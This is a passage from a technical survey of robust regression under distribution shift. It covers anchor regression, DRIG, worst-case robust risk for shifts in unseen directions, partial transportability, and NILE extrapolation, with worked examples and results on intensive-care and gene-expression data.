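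Let $G_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_1[XX^\top] - \mathbb{E}_2[XX^\top]$. Its eigenvalues are positive in directions where environment 1 varies more and negative where environment 2 does. The method replaces them with their absolute values, which gives a matrix $|G_\Delta|$ that treats both kinds of difference as shifts. It then minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(b) + R_2(b)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(b - b^\star)^\top |G_\Delta|\,(b - b^\star),$$

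where $b^\star$ solves $G_\Delta b = \mathbb{E}_1[XY] - \mathbb{E}_2[XY]$. The scale of $\gamma$ is different again. Here $\gamma = 0$ is least squares on the pooled data, and the one-input example needs $\gamma = 17$ to reach the slope 1.05.

This objective is also a worst-case risk, over all distributions whose second moments stay below a limit that grows with $\gamma$. The proof needs no structural model, because the squared-error risk of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments of $(X, Y)$, so limiting the moments limits the risk. The result therefore holds even if the true relationship is nonlinear or the causal graph differs between the two environments.

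With such weak assumptions about the training data, the analyst has to assume more about the test data. In anchor regression, the structural model gives a reason to expect new hospitals to differ along the same directions as the old ones. Without such a model, the analyst can only assume that a new hospital's second moments stay within the limit.

Berarducci and colleagues simulate a case in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and each environment shifts a different input. As $\gamma$ grows, their estimates approach the causal coefficients, 1 and 0. Anchor regression with an environment label doesn't recover them, because requiring equal average residuals in two environments gives only one condition for two coefficients. In another simulation, with a hidden confounder and an intervention that also acts on $Y$, the estimates approach 0.44 and $-0.92$, which are useful for prediction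 but have no causal meaning.

They choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, minimising the penalty term on held-out data. With unlimited data, that term always falls as $\gamma$ rises, so the procedure favours the largest $\gamma$ that sampling error allows. This gives no information about how far future environments will shift.

The method's results on gene-expression data varied with sample size. After training on all 12,605 cells, it predicted worse than least squares in about 75% of 417 unseen environments, usually by a small margin. With only 100 cells from each training environment, it predicted better than least squares in about 77% of the unseen environments. Confounding alone would not produce this pattern, since the disadvantage that confounding gives least squares does not shrink as the sample grows. The gain with fewer cells looks more like the usual benefit of a penalty in small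 samples.

### Results on intensive-care data

The largest application of anchor regression so far is the study by Londschien and colleagues of nine intensive-care databases, which used the database as the anchor. They predicted the levels of creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead and lactate (a marker of poor circulation) 4 hours ahead, as well as acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8. Six of the databases had similar patients, and they tested on each of these in turn after training on the other five. They set aside the remaining three in advance as dissimilar and, in the main comparisons, used them only for testing. One covers a Chinese children's hospital, one contains only patients with suspected infection, and one has sparse records from the Chicago area.

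They fitted linear anchor regression and a new version, *anchor boosting*, which minimises the same kind of loss with a sum of small decision trees. The theorem covers only linear models, so its guarantee does not apply to anchor boosting.

The gains were small. For creatinine, anchor boosting with $\gamma > 1$ reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and 3% on the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1–3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. Kidney-injury predictions improved by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital, measured by a standard score for predicting rare events. Elsewhere there was little or no improvement over $\gamma = 1$, and the researchers called the results "not uniformly positive".

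They argue that these percentages understate the benefit, so for each test database they also asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match the imported model. Anchor boosting roughly doubled that number for one Boston database, and linear anchor regression did the same for three others. At the children's hospital, where the percentage gain was largest, a local model needed fewer than 100 patients to match the imported model, whether or not the imported model was trained with the penalty, so a hospital in that position would do better to collect 100 records of its own.

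The noise levels may explain part of the modest gain. Error differed between databases by much more than any choice of $\gamma$ could change it, so the databases with the highest error were not always the ones that had shifted most. Cross-validation that left out one database at a time typically picked a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which suited the similar databases but was too low for the three dissimilar ones. An analyst who relied on it would probably miss some of the gain on the databases where the gain is largest. Knowing the size of the shifts in advance would not be enough to choose $\gamma$ either, because the best value depended on the ordinary penalty on the coefficients. When the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ fell about tenfold, and they know of no explanation.

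The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. For lactate, every anchor tested could improve linear predictions on three of the databases. These anchors included diagnosis codes, which violate the model because staff assign them at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition affects them. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates such violations. Part of the gain may also come from the penalty acting as general regularisation, which would have little to do with the anchor's directions.

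In these data, records from a few local patients often improved prediction more than a better penalty did. With very few local patients, the imported model worked best unchanged. With somewhat more, it worked best as a starting point that was then refitted to the local records. For five of the six similar databases, the imported data improved prediction about as much as records from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would have, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

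## Test shifts in directions absent from training

Anchor regression and DRIG protect against larger versions of the shifts in the training environments. In the earlier example of two drugs whose doses rise together, either method can protect against a new hospital that raises both doses five times as far. Neither gives a guarantee for a hospital that raises the first dose and lowers the second. For linear predictors, Kostin and colleagues derive how well any method could do at that hospital.

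### Seen and unseen directions

Their model extends the earlier example to several inputs, with $X = A + n$ and $Y = \beta^\top X + u$. Only the shift $A$ differs between environments, and one training environment, the reference, has $A = 0$. Unlike anchor regression, the model excludes shifts that act on the response or the hidden confounder, because the argument depends on how much can be learned about $\beta$ from the data.

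The space of seen directions is

$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{range}\Big[\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[A_e A_e^\top\big]\Big].$$

The subspace $\mathcal S$ contains every direction in which some training environment shifts the mean or variance of the inputs. The causal coefficients split into two perpendicular parts, $\beta = \beta^{\mathcal S} + \beta^{\perp}$, with $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ in $\mathcal S$. The training data identify only $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, because for any vector $\alpha$ perpendicular to $\mathcal S$, the coefficients $\beta^{\mathcal S} + \alpha$ fit every training environment equally well if the covariance of $n$ and $u$ and the variance of $u$ are adjusted to compensate.

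With the two drugs, $\mathcal S$ is the line through the origin and $(1, 1)$. If the true effects are 1 and 0, then $\beta^{\mathcal S} = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\beta^\perp = (0.5, -0.5)$.

Test shifts get the same treatment. Kostin and colleagues assume a bound on their second moments of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' R R^\top,$$

where $M_{\text{seen}}$ covers directions in $\mathcal S$ and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors outside it. The number $\gamma'$ is the largest mean squared shift along any new direction. A hospital that raises only the first drug by one unit moves partly along $(1,1)$ and partly along $(1,-1)$. To cover it with a bound of this form, the analyst has to allow a mean squared shift of 1 in each of the two directions, although the actual shift has only half that in each.

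Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when data narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Here that quantity is the worst-case risk, since each model that fits the training data implies a different value. Kostin and colleagues therefore maximise the risk first over the shifts and then over the models that fit, and call the result the *worst-case robust risk*. It is always well defined, and its minimum over all predictors is the best guarantee that any method can give from those training distributions.

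### The best achievable guarantee

With new directions, a finite guarantee depends on the known bound that Kostin and colleagues assume on the length of $\beta$, which they call $C$. The unidentified part can then be no longer than

$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}.$$

Under this assumption, their Theorem 3.1 gives the worst-case robust risk of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$ as

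$$\underbrace{R_0(b)}_{\text{reference risk}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^{\mathcal S} - b)}_{\text{seen shifts}} + \underbrace{\gamma'\,\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|\big)^2}_{\text{new shifts}}.$$

The first term is the risk in the reference environment, which the analyst can estimate directly. The second is the usual added risk from shifts along seen directions, and it involves only the identified part of $\beta$. The third comes from shifts along new directions, which change the error in proportion to the gap between the causal coefficients and $b$ along those directions. The predictor's component along the new directions has length $\|R^\top b\|$. The causal component can have any length up to $C_{\ker}$ and point in any of these directions. In the worst model that fits the data, it has length $C_{\ker}$ and points opposite to the predictor's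 component, so the gap has length $C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|$.

If the test shifts include no new directions, $\gamma' = 0$ and the third term is zero. The analyst can then set $b = \beta^{\mathcal S}$, which makes the second term zero for every $\gamma$. The best achievable risk therefore never exceeds $R_0(\beta^{\mathcal S})$, and it levels off as the shifts grow.

With new directions, the third term is at least $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$ whatever the predictor does, so the best achievable risk grows without limit as $\gamma'$ increases, and linearly once $\gamma'$ is large. The analyst can still control $\|R^\top b\|$. Kostin and colleagues prove that once $\gamma'$ passes a threshold, the best predictor has $R^\top b = 0$, so it ignores the inputs along the new directions, which they call abstaining. In the two-drug example, the unseen direction is $(1, -1)$, so abstaining means giving both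 drugs the same coefficient. The predictor then uses the total dose and ignores how it is divided between the drugs.

Below the threshold, the best predictor uses some of the information in those directions, and it uses more as $\gamma'$ falls. At $\gamma' = 0$, it is the minimax predictor for the seen shifts alone.

### Two inputs, worked in full

Take two inputs whose noise in the reference environment is uncorrelated, with variance 1 each. The training environments shift only input 1, so $\mathcal S$ is the first axis. The identified part is $\beta^{\mathcal S} = (1, 0)$ and the assumed bound is $C = \sqrt2$, which gives $C_{\ker} = 1$. The causal coefficient of input 2 can therefore be anything between $-1$ and 1. Least squares on the reference environment has coefficients $(2, 0.5)$ and risk 1, so

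$$R_0(b) = 1 + (b_1 - 2)^2 + (b_2 - 0.5)^2.$$

Suppose first that only input 1 shifts at test time, with $M_{\text{seen}}$ equal to 1 for input 1 and 0 elsewhere. The best coefficient on input 1 is $1 + 1/(1+\gamma)$, and the lowest worst-case risk is $1 + \gamma/(1+\gamma)$. This risk is 1.8 at $\gamma = 4$ and stays below 2 however large the shifts become. Least squares has a worst-case risk of $1 + \gamma$, which is 5 at $\gamma = 4$.

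Suppose input 2 shifts instead, with mean square up to 4, so that a typical shift can be twice the input's standard deviation in training. The worst-case risk of least squares is then $4(1 + 0.5)^2 + 1 = 10$. The predictor $(2, 0)$, which leaves out input 2, has a worst-case risk of $4 \times 1^2 + 1.25 = 5.25$. The 1.25 is its risk in the reference environment, which is 0.25 higher than that of least squares.

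| Largest mean squared shift of input 2 ($\gamma'$) | Least squares $(2, 0.5)$ | Abstaining $(2, 0)$ | Best achievable | Best coefficient of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0 |

Abstaining becomes optimal at $\gamma' = 0.5$, when the shifts are still smaller than the ordinary variation of the input. The general threshold formula of Kostin and colleagues gives a higher value, 1, because it is only a sufficient condition.

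These are the risks of each predictor under its own worst model. The worst model for least squares has a causal coefficient of $-1$, because least squares predicts that the response rises by half a unit for each unit of input 2, when it actually falls by one. Least squares has the lower risk if the causal coefficient is above about 0.19, which is true of about two-fifths of the possible values. At a coefficient of 1, least squares has risk 2 and the abstaining predictor 5.25. Nothing in the data makes a coefficient of $-1$ more likely than a coefficient of 1, so the reason to abstain is to have a worst-case guarantee.

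### Why the earlier estimators lose their advantage

Neither anchor regression nor least squares includes a penalty on coefficients along unseen directions. Corollary 3.2 of Kostin and colleagues states the consequence. They assume that the training environments differ in their means, and they write $M_{\text{anchor}}$ for the mean squared training shift. The worst-case robust risk of anchor regression then grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate

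$$\Big(C_{\ker} + \big\|RR^\top(\Sigma_n + \gamma M_{\text{anchor}})^{-1} c\big\|\Big)^2,$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the covariance matrix of $n$, and $c$ is the covariance between $n$ and the part of $Y$ that $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ leaves unexplained. Pooled least squares has the same rate with $\gamma = 1$. Above the threshold, the best achievable rate is $C_{\ker}^2$. The extra term in the formula is the length of the method's own coefficients along the new directions.

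In the two-input example, suppose the training shifts of input 1 have mean square 1. Pooled least squares then has coefficients $(1.5, 0.5)$, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 9$ has $(1.1, 0.5)$, so the penalty corrects only the first coefficient. If only input 2 shifts at test time, the risks of both predictors rise by 2.25 for each unit of $\gamma'$, compared with 1 for the abstaining predictor. At $\gamma' = 4$, the worst-case robust risk is 10.25 for pooled least squares and 10.81 for anchor regression. Anchor regression is slightly worse because its protection against shifts of input 1 reduces accuracy and has no benefit when input 1 does not shift.

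Correlation between the inputs can widen this gap. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation 0.6 and least squares on the reference environment still gives $(2, 0.5)$, then anchor regression approaches $(1, 1.1)$ as $\gamma$ grows. Input 2 carries some of the same information as input 1, so its coefficient rises as that of input 1 falls. The risk then grows by 4.41 for each unit of $\gamma'$, almost twice the rate for least squares on the reference environment. With a correlation of $-0.5$ the opposite happens, and the coefficient of input 2 shrinks to zero.

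Anchor regression remains close to optimal when the new shifts are very small. Kostin and colleagues show that the same conclusions hold for DRIG, whose protected directions also lie inside $\mathcal S$.

### Simulated data

Kostin and colleagues first checked the theory on data simulated from their own model. They used 15 inputs and seven training environments, one of them the reference. Each of the other six had a random mean shift of length 1, so the training shifts covered six of the 15 directions. Along the other nine, they chose the causal coefficients to point against the coefficients least squares would learn, which is the worst case for least squares.

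In the first test, the new environments shifted only along the six directions seen in training, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 10. The risks of anchor regression and of the predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk levelled off, while the risk of least squares rose linearly. In the second test, $\gamma$ was fixed at 40 and the environments also shifted along two new directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. All three risks rose linearly, but those of anchor regression and least squares rose much more steeply than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical lower bound.

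The simulation follows the model exactly and uses the least favourable coefficients, so it confirms the formulas and shows that the predictor can be estimated from samples. It does not show how often real coefficients are this unfavourable. The worst-case robust predictor also used the true value of $\gamma'$, which an analyst would have to guess.

### Gene-expression data

The real-data test used a Perturb-seq experiment, in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure the activity of many genes in each cell. The data cover 162,751 human cells and 622 genes. Kostin and colleagues kept the 28 genes that were active in all the undisturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Reducing the activity of each of those three genes shifts the inputs in a different way.

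For each target gene, they fitted every method three times, each time on the 10,691 undisturbed cells plus 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been knocked down. The test cells came from the same knockdown, excluding the 20 used for training, and from the knockdowns of the other two input genes, with 0, 33, 67 or 100% coming from the other two. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by using only the 10% of knockdown cells closest to the undisturbed average, then the closest 20%, and so on up to 90%.

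They compared five methods: least squares, anchor regression, DRIG, their own worst-case robust predictor, and invariant causal prediction, which keeps only inputs whose relationship with the target passes a test for being the same in all environments. They plotted test error averaged over the 28 genes and three fits. With no unseen directions, anchor regression and DRIG performed best. At 33% unseen directions, both were already worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor outperformed them all. Its lead grew with the share of unseen directions. As the shift became stronger, the error of the older robust methods rose markedly, while the worst-case robust predictor's error changed little.

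So the ranking reverses between the first condition and the second, and choosing a method from only one condition would give the wrong choice for the other. A knockdown is not the kind of additive shift that the theory assumes, so the theory did not guarantee that the new predictor would succeed there.

The size of its lead is harder to interpret, because the settings were fixed and unequal. All three penalty methods used $\gamma = 50$. Anchor regression usually weights each environment's shift by its share of the data, which is 0.2% for 20 of 10,711 cells. If the researchers followed that convention, $\gamma = 50$ protects only against shifts with about 9% of the squared size of the training shift. For their own predictor, they assumed a mean squared shift of 50 in every direction and set $C_{\ker} = 1$. Expression in the pair of genes they plot runs from about 0 to 4, so no real knockdown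 comes near a mean square of 50. A penalty that strong probably makes the predictor ignore the unseen directions almost completely. The comparison did not include ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients without using the environments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing which directions were unseen.

### What the coefficient bound assumes

The analyst has to choose $C$ before seeing the guarantee, and the data can rule out the choice only when $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ alone is longer than $C$. In the two-input example with $\gamma' = 4$, raising $C$ from $\sqrt2$ to 2 increases the worst-case robust risk of the abstaining predictor from 5.25 to 13.25 and that of least squares from 10 to 20.9, but the best predictor is still $(2, 0)$. A wrong guess at $C$ can therefore make the guaranteed risk badly wrong without changing the predictor, at least when the new shifts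 are large.

The shape of the bound matters more. Limiting the length of $\beta$ centres the possible coefficients on zero, so shrinking to zero is the safest choice. Suppose instead that a clinician is confident that confounding has distorted the coefficient of input 2 by at most 1 in either direction. Least squares gives 0.5, so the causal coefficient lies between $-0.5$ and 1.5. At $\gamma' = 4$, the worst-case risk is now $4 \times 1^2 + 1 = 5$ for least squares and $4 \times 1.5^2 + 1.25 = 10.25$ for the abstaining predictor. The ranking has reversed, although the training data and the shifts are the same. The decision to ignore an input that has never shifted therefore depends on whether the analyst has better grounds for believing that its effect is small or that its confounding is weak.

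The bound also depends on units, because measuring a dose in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its coefficient by 1,000. The bound is meaningful only when the inputs are on comparable scales.

Seen and unseen directions are hard to tell apart in a finite sample, because chance differences between two hospitals make every direction look slightly shifted. Kostin and colleagues suggest discarding the directions with small shifts or, when the environments differ only in their means, using the known number of shift directions. They estimate $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ by running anchor regression or DRIG with a very large $\gamma$ and keeping the part that lies in $\mathcal S$. Their proof that the resulting predictor converges to the right one assumes that this estimation step works, which other researchers have conjectured for anchor regression.

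### Partial transportability: a causal diagram in place of a bound

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) addresses the same problem without assuming linearity or bounded coefficients. The analyst supplies a causal diagram and marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between each training environment and the new one. The method then computes the largest error a given classifier could have in any new environment consistent with the diagram and the training data.

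Jalaldoust and colleagues' smallest example has one binary input $X$, a binary response $Y$ and a hidden confounder. Each person has a hidden type, which consists of a value of $X$ and one of four rules for $Y$: always 0, always 1, the same as $X$, or the opposite of $X$. A model is therefore a table of eight probabilities, one for each type. They search over one table for each environment, and the tables for the two training environments must reproduce the observed data. The new environment shares the mechanism of $Y$ with the first training environment and the mechanism of $X$ with the second, so the corresponding probabilities must agree. Finding the largest possible error under these constraints is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly. The classifier that always answers the opposite of $X$ errs in roughly 10% of cases in the first training environment and 6% in the second.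 Its worst-case error in the new environment is 18%, the lowest that any classifier can guarantee.

They prove that the same construction gives a tight bound for any set of discrete variables. For larger problems, neural networks replace the tables, and two environments share a network wherever they share a mechanism in the diagram.

Another of their examples has ten binary causes of $Y$, a variable $W$ that shares a hidden confounder with $Y$, and a variable $Z$ that $Y$ influences. The mechanism of $W$ can change between environments, but that of $Z$ is fixed. A classifier that uses the causes and $W$ has error rates of 1% and 4% in training but about 90% in the worst new environment. Using the causes alone gives an error rate of 20% everywhere, while copying $Z$ gives a worst-case error rate of about 5%. The best predictor here uses none of the causes, because the diagram guarantees that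 $Z$ keeps its relationship with $Y$.

To find the best classifier, their algorithm repeatedly constructs the worst environment for the current classifier, then refits the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the environments constructed so far. They tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this link to change. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features with a stable relationship to the label. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their algorithm reached about 0.25, as did a classifier trained on the same images in grey. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because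 the other methods had no access to the diagram.

No coefficient bound is necessary here because a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, but the analyst must supply a diagram that marks which mechanisms can change. If too few are marked, the guarantee fails when an unmarked mechanism changes, and if too many are marked, the bound may be too close to 1 to be useful. The linear theory requires less knowledge of this kind because it assumes the same additive form of shift for every input.

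### Choosing the next environment

Kostin and colleagues also suggest using the theory to choose which data to collect next, but leave this for future work. Given a predictor, the analyst can find the model, among those that fit the training data, under which the predictor has the highest error, and then collect data from an environment that would reduce that error. For least squares, the unidentified coefficients of this worst-case model point in the opposite direction to the least-squares ones. If least squares gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.25 to two inputs that have never shifted, the direction to investigate shifts the first input twice as far as the second.

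The two-input example shows how much data from a well-chosen environment can reduce risk. At $\gamma' = 4$, no predictor can guarantee a risk below 5.25 without such data. Enough data from a hospital where input 2 shifts would reveal that input's causal coefficient $\beta_2$. The best achievable risk would then be $1 + 0.8(\beta_2 - 0.5)^2$, which is 2.8 if $\beta_2 = -1$ and lower for every other value the bound allows.

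When two inputs are unseen, observing one new shift direction may barely improve the guarantee. The example can be extended with a third input, also unseen, that has a least-squares coefficient of 0.25 and noise uncorrelated with the others. If inputs 2 and 3 can each shift with mean square 4, the lowest risk that can be guaranteed is 5.31. If input 2 then shifts at the next hospital and its causal coefficient is found to be 0, the guaranteed risk falls only to 5.26, because input 3 could still account for the whole unidentified length of 1. An environment in which both inputs vary independently would identify both coefficients at once and bring the best achievable risk below 3, whatever the coefficients are. An analyst who can run an experiment should therefore randomise all the unseen inputs that might shift later, instead of changing them one at a time and stopping early.

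## Nonlinear predictors and inputs outside the training range

An experiment that randomises every input identifies all the causal coefficients of a linear model, and those coefficients apply at any dose because the model is linear. Two points fix a straight line, so an analyst who knows the function between doses of 0 and 10 also knows it at 50. If the function can curve in any way, data from patients on doses between 0 and 10 provide no information about its value at 50, or even at 11.

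Suppose the training data cover doses of a drug from 0 to 10, and over that range each unit lowers a patient's score by half a point. Above 10, the effect might continue, level off or reverse. The change in the score at a dose of 14 could therefore be $-7$, $-5$ or $-3$, and all three curves fit the training data equally well.

The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space where it can produce points. The earlier examples used normal noise, which can take any value, so the support was the whole line and the problem did not arise. Real samples always lie in a bounded region, as Christiansen and colleagues point out, so in practice an analyst needs an assumption about the function outside that region, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

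### Two impossibility results

Proposition 4.7 of Christiansen and colleagues covers the case where the causal function may be any continuous function. It assumes that the training data identify this function completely on the support of $X$, and that the interventions are of the well-behaved kind described earlier (all of them preserve the confounding, or at least one removes it). Even so, generalisation is impossible if the interventions can move the inputs into a region outside the support. For any predictor $\bar f$ and any number $c$, there is a model that fits the training distribution and under which the worst-case risk of $\bar f$ exceeds the lowest possible worst-case risk by at least $c$.

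To build that model, the proof takes a region outside the support that some intervention reaches with probability $p$. The rival causal function equals the true one on the support and $\bar f(x) + t$ on that region, with any continuous curve joining the two. Both models produce the same training data because their causal functions differ only where there are no data. After the intervention, the offset $t$ adds about $p\,t^2$ to the risk of $\bar f$. The confounding term can cancel some of this, but it grows only linearly in $t$, so a large enough $t$ makes the excess risk as large as desired.

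Suppose the response noise has variance 5, as in the vasopressor example, and a new hospital gives 10% of its patients doses above the training range, under a protocol that ignores severity. If the true curve differs from the prediction by 20 points at those doses, the risk is at least $5 + 0.1 \times 400 = 45$, compared with 5 for someone who knew the curve. A more flexible model or more patients from the old hospitals would not reduce this gap.

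Proposition 4.9 is about an exogenous variable $A$, such as a hospital's policy, that affects the inputs through $X = g(A) + n$. The causal function is now linear, but $g$ may be any continuous function, and future interventions set $A$ to values outside its training range. With hidden confounding, generalisation is again impossible, and every predictor other than the causal function can do arbitrarily badly.

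In the one-input example, $X = g(A) + n$ and $Y = X + u$, where $n$ and $u$ have variance 2 and covariance 1. In training, $A$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and $g(a) = a$, but future values of $A$ can lie anywhere between $-3$ and $3$. If $g(a) = a$ also holds outside the training range, the minimax slope is 1.09, with a worst-case risk of 1.91. If $g$ instead bends sharply there, so that $g(3) = 30$, the slope 1.09 has a worst-case risk of 9.3. The causal slope of 1 has a risk of 2 in both cases but is not minimax in either. No single slope therefore comes arbitrarily close to the minimum worst-case risk in every model.

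This second failure is much milder than the first. In the example, the worst-case risk of the causal slope is at most $1/3$ above the minimum, however $g$ continues. Using the causal function gives up only the small gain available from the confounding. In Proposition 4.7, by contrast, every predictor's loss is unbounded.

The result for $A$ matters when $A$ is a hospital label, because a new hospital is a category with an unknown effect on the inputs and may move them outside the support. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that anchor regression extends to nonlinear models only under strong restrictions on $g$, and their Proposition 4.8 gives a sufficient restriction. If the training data also determine $g$ at the future values of $A$, a shift in $A$ is equivalent to a shift in $X$ that preserves the confounding, so the results for shifts in $X$ apply.

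### What varied environments contribute

Varied environments solve the confounding problem only at doses that the training hospitals use. A third hospital with doses between 0 and 10 makes the estimate of the curve more precise within that range. A hospital with doses up to 15 extends the range over which the curve can be estimated, provided that doses there also vary for reasons unrelated to severity.

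In the earlier calculation with two environments, the second environment identified the causal slope, but extending that slope to larger shifts depended on linearity.

With several inputs, the support depends on which combinations of values occur in the training data. Two drugs may each occur at high doses but never together, and a flexible function can then take any value for a patient who receives high doses of both. In a linear model, 20 shifted environments plus the reference can identify the coefficients of 20 inputs. If the function is unrestricted and any combination of high and low values can occur at test time, the training data would have to cover all $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million. Assuming that the inputs act separately would greatly reduce this number, but that is again an assumption about the function. Christiansen and colleagues regard data augmentation, which adds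 altered copies of training examples, as another way to widen the support.

### Function classes that fix the continuation

Generalisation becomes possible again if the class of candidate functions is small enough that any two functions that agree on the support agree everywhere (Assumption 2 of Christiansen and colleagues). Under this assumption, their Proposition 4.4 extends the earlier positive result, showing that generalisation is possible to shifts of any size if the training data identify the causal function on the support and the interventions are well-behaved.

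At least two classes of functions meet the condition. The first contains all weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, such as $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, as long as no function in the list is a weighted sum of the others on the support. The second contains differentiable functions that continue beyond the support in a straight line, matching their value and slope at its edge.

The condition assumes that the function is known exactly on the support. With finite data, small errors can grow quickly outside it. If an analyst fits a quadratic to doses between 0 and 1 and overestimates the coefficient of $x^2$ by 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 within that range but 10 at a dose of 10.

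A weaker assumption is that the function cannot change too fast. Let its slope be at most $K$ in size, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a possible test input to the nearest point of the training support. Suppose that at least one intervention removes the confounding, so the causal function is minimax. Proposition 4.5 states that any function in the class that equals the causal function on the support has a worst-case risk above the minimum by at most

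$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the response noise. Two functions that agree at the edge of the support can each change by at most $K\delta$ over a distance $\delta$, so they differ by at most $2K\delta$. The first term is the square of this difference, and the second bounds the confounding term by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For the vasopressor example, suppose one unit of dose changes the score by at most 1 point ($K = 1$) and future doses go at most half a unit beyond the training range ($\delta = 0.5$). With $\sigma = \sqrt5$, the bound is $1 + 4.47 = 5.47$, so the worst-case risk could be as high as 10.47, about double the causal function's risk of 5. If every intervention removes the confounding, the second term disappears and the risk is at most 6.

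An analyst can improve on this bound by choosing how the predictor continues outside the training range. With one input, predicting the value at the edge of the range for every dose beyond it limits the error to $K\delta$ instead of $2K\delta$, which lowers the bound in the example from 5.47 to 2.49. Christiansen and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are sharp. Proposition 4.6 gives a similar bound when all the interventions preserve the confounding. If the analyst starts from the exact minimax predictor, the constants in that bound are 12 and 32 in place of the two fours.

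### NILE: linear continuation with an instrument

Christiansen and colleagues base an estimator called NILE (nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator) on the straight-line assumption. It estimates the causal function from data on a single input $X$, a response $Y$ and an instrument $A$.

Inside an interval $[a, b]$, NILE represents the function as a weighted sum of $k$ B-splines, which are smooth bumps, each covering a short part of the interval. Outside the interval, the function continues in a straight line. Estimating $k$ weights requires at least $k$ instruments, so NILE creates them by applying a second set of $k$ splines to $A$. It then minimises

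$$\sum_i \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat r(A_i)^2 + \mu \int_a^b f''(x)^2\,dx,$$

where $\hat r(A_i)$ is a smooth prediction of the residual $Y_i - f(X_i)$ from the instrument. The second term penalises errors that vary with $A$. It is a nonlinear version of the penalty in anchor regression, with $\lambda$ equal to $\gamma - 1$. The third term penalises curvature.

The algorithm has five steps:

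1. Set $a$ and $b$ to the smallest and largest observed inputs and construct the two sets of splines.
2. Choose the smoothness of $\hat r$ and the curvature penalty $\mu$ by tenfold cross-validation.
3. Search for the smallest $\lambda$ at which a statistical test, at the 5% level, no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are unrelated to the instrument.
4. Multiply $\mu$ by $1 + \lambda$, so that the curvature penalty keeps its relative weight.
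5. Refit the function and extend it in straight lines at both ends.

Step 3 uses the same idea as PULSE, but NILE's default test is slightly stricter and checks whether the residuals have mean zero and constant variance at every value of $A$.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk of the estimate converges to the minimum as the sample grows if the true function belongs to the spline class, the instrument is informative enough and at least one intervention removes the confounding. Their proof applies to a version of the method in which the analyst fixes the interval and the smoothing in advance.

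They tested NILE on simulated samples of 200 cases, with 50 splines. The instrument, the confounder $H$ and the remaining noise terms were uniform between $-1$ and $1$. The response was $Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2\varepsilon_Y$, and the input was a weighted sum of the instrument, the confounder and noise. For each setting, they drew 100 random causal functions and measured the worst-case risk over interventions that set $X$ to a fixed value in a range of increasing width. The lowest possible risk was 0.043. They compared NILE with NPREGIV-1, a nonparametric instrumental-variable method, and with a least-squares spline that had the same straight-line extension as NILE.

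In their most strongly confounded setting, the input was $X = \sqrt{1/3}\,A + \sqrt{2/3}\,H$. The largest possible input, 1.39, occurs only when $H = 1$, so the conditional mean there is 0.3 above the causal function. If an intervention sets every input to this value, the conditional mean has a risk of 0.133, three times the minimum, even without any extrapolation.

NPREGIV-1 did slightly better than NILE inside the training range but became unreliable outside it. There, NILE's advantage over both other methods grew as the confounding or the instrument became stronger. The test selected an average $\lambda$ of 0.015 without confounding, which rose to 2.4 and 5.1 as the confounding increased. When there was no confounding, or the instrument had no effect on $X$, NILE gave the same results as least squares.

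The design favoured NILE because every causal function was linear outside the middle 90% of the inputs, so Christiansen and colleagues also tested functions that curved there. NILE's risk under strong interventions rose with the curvature, but linear extrapolation helped even when the linearity assumption was badly wrong. They also suspect that some of the gain under strong confounding came from the heavier curvature penalty in step 4, for which they have no theoretical guarantee.

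In a separate test inside the training range, NILE estimated a nonlinear causal function more accurately than four other instrumental-variable methods (Smooth IV, Sieve IV, Deep IV and Kernel IV), even with half the data. NILE can in principle handle several inputs, but the computation becomes burdensome with more than a few.

### Engression: information from the noise

Most regression models add the noise after the function, as in $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$. In such a model, as *Progression* (2024) explains, the distribution of the response at input $x$ contains information about $f$ only at that one point. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, instead assume that the noise enters before the function:

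$$Y = g(X + \eta),$$

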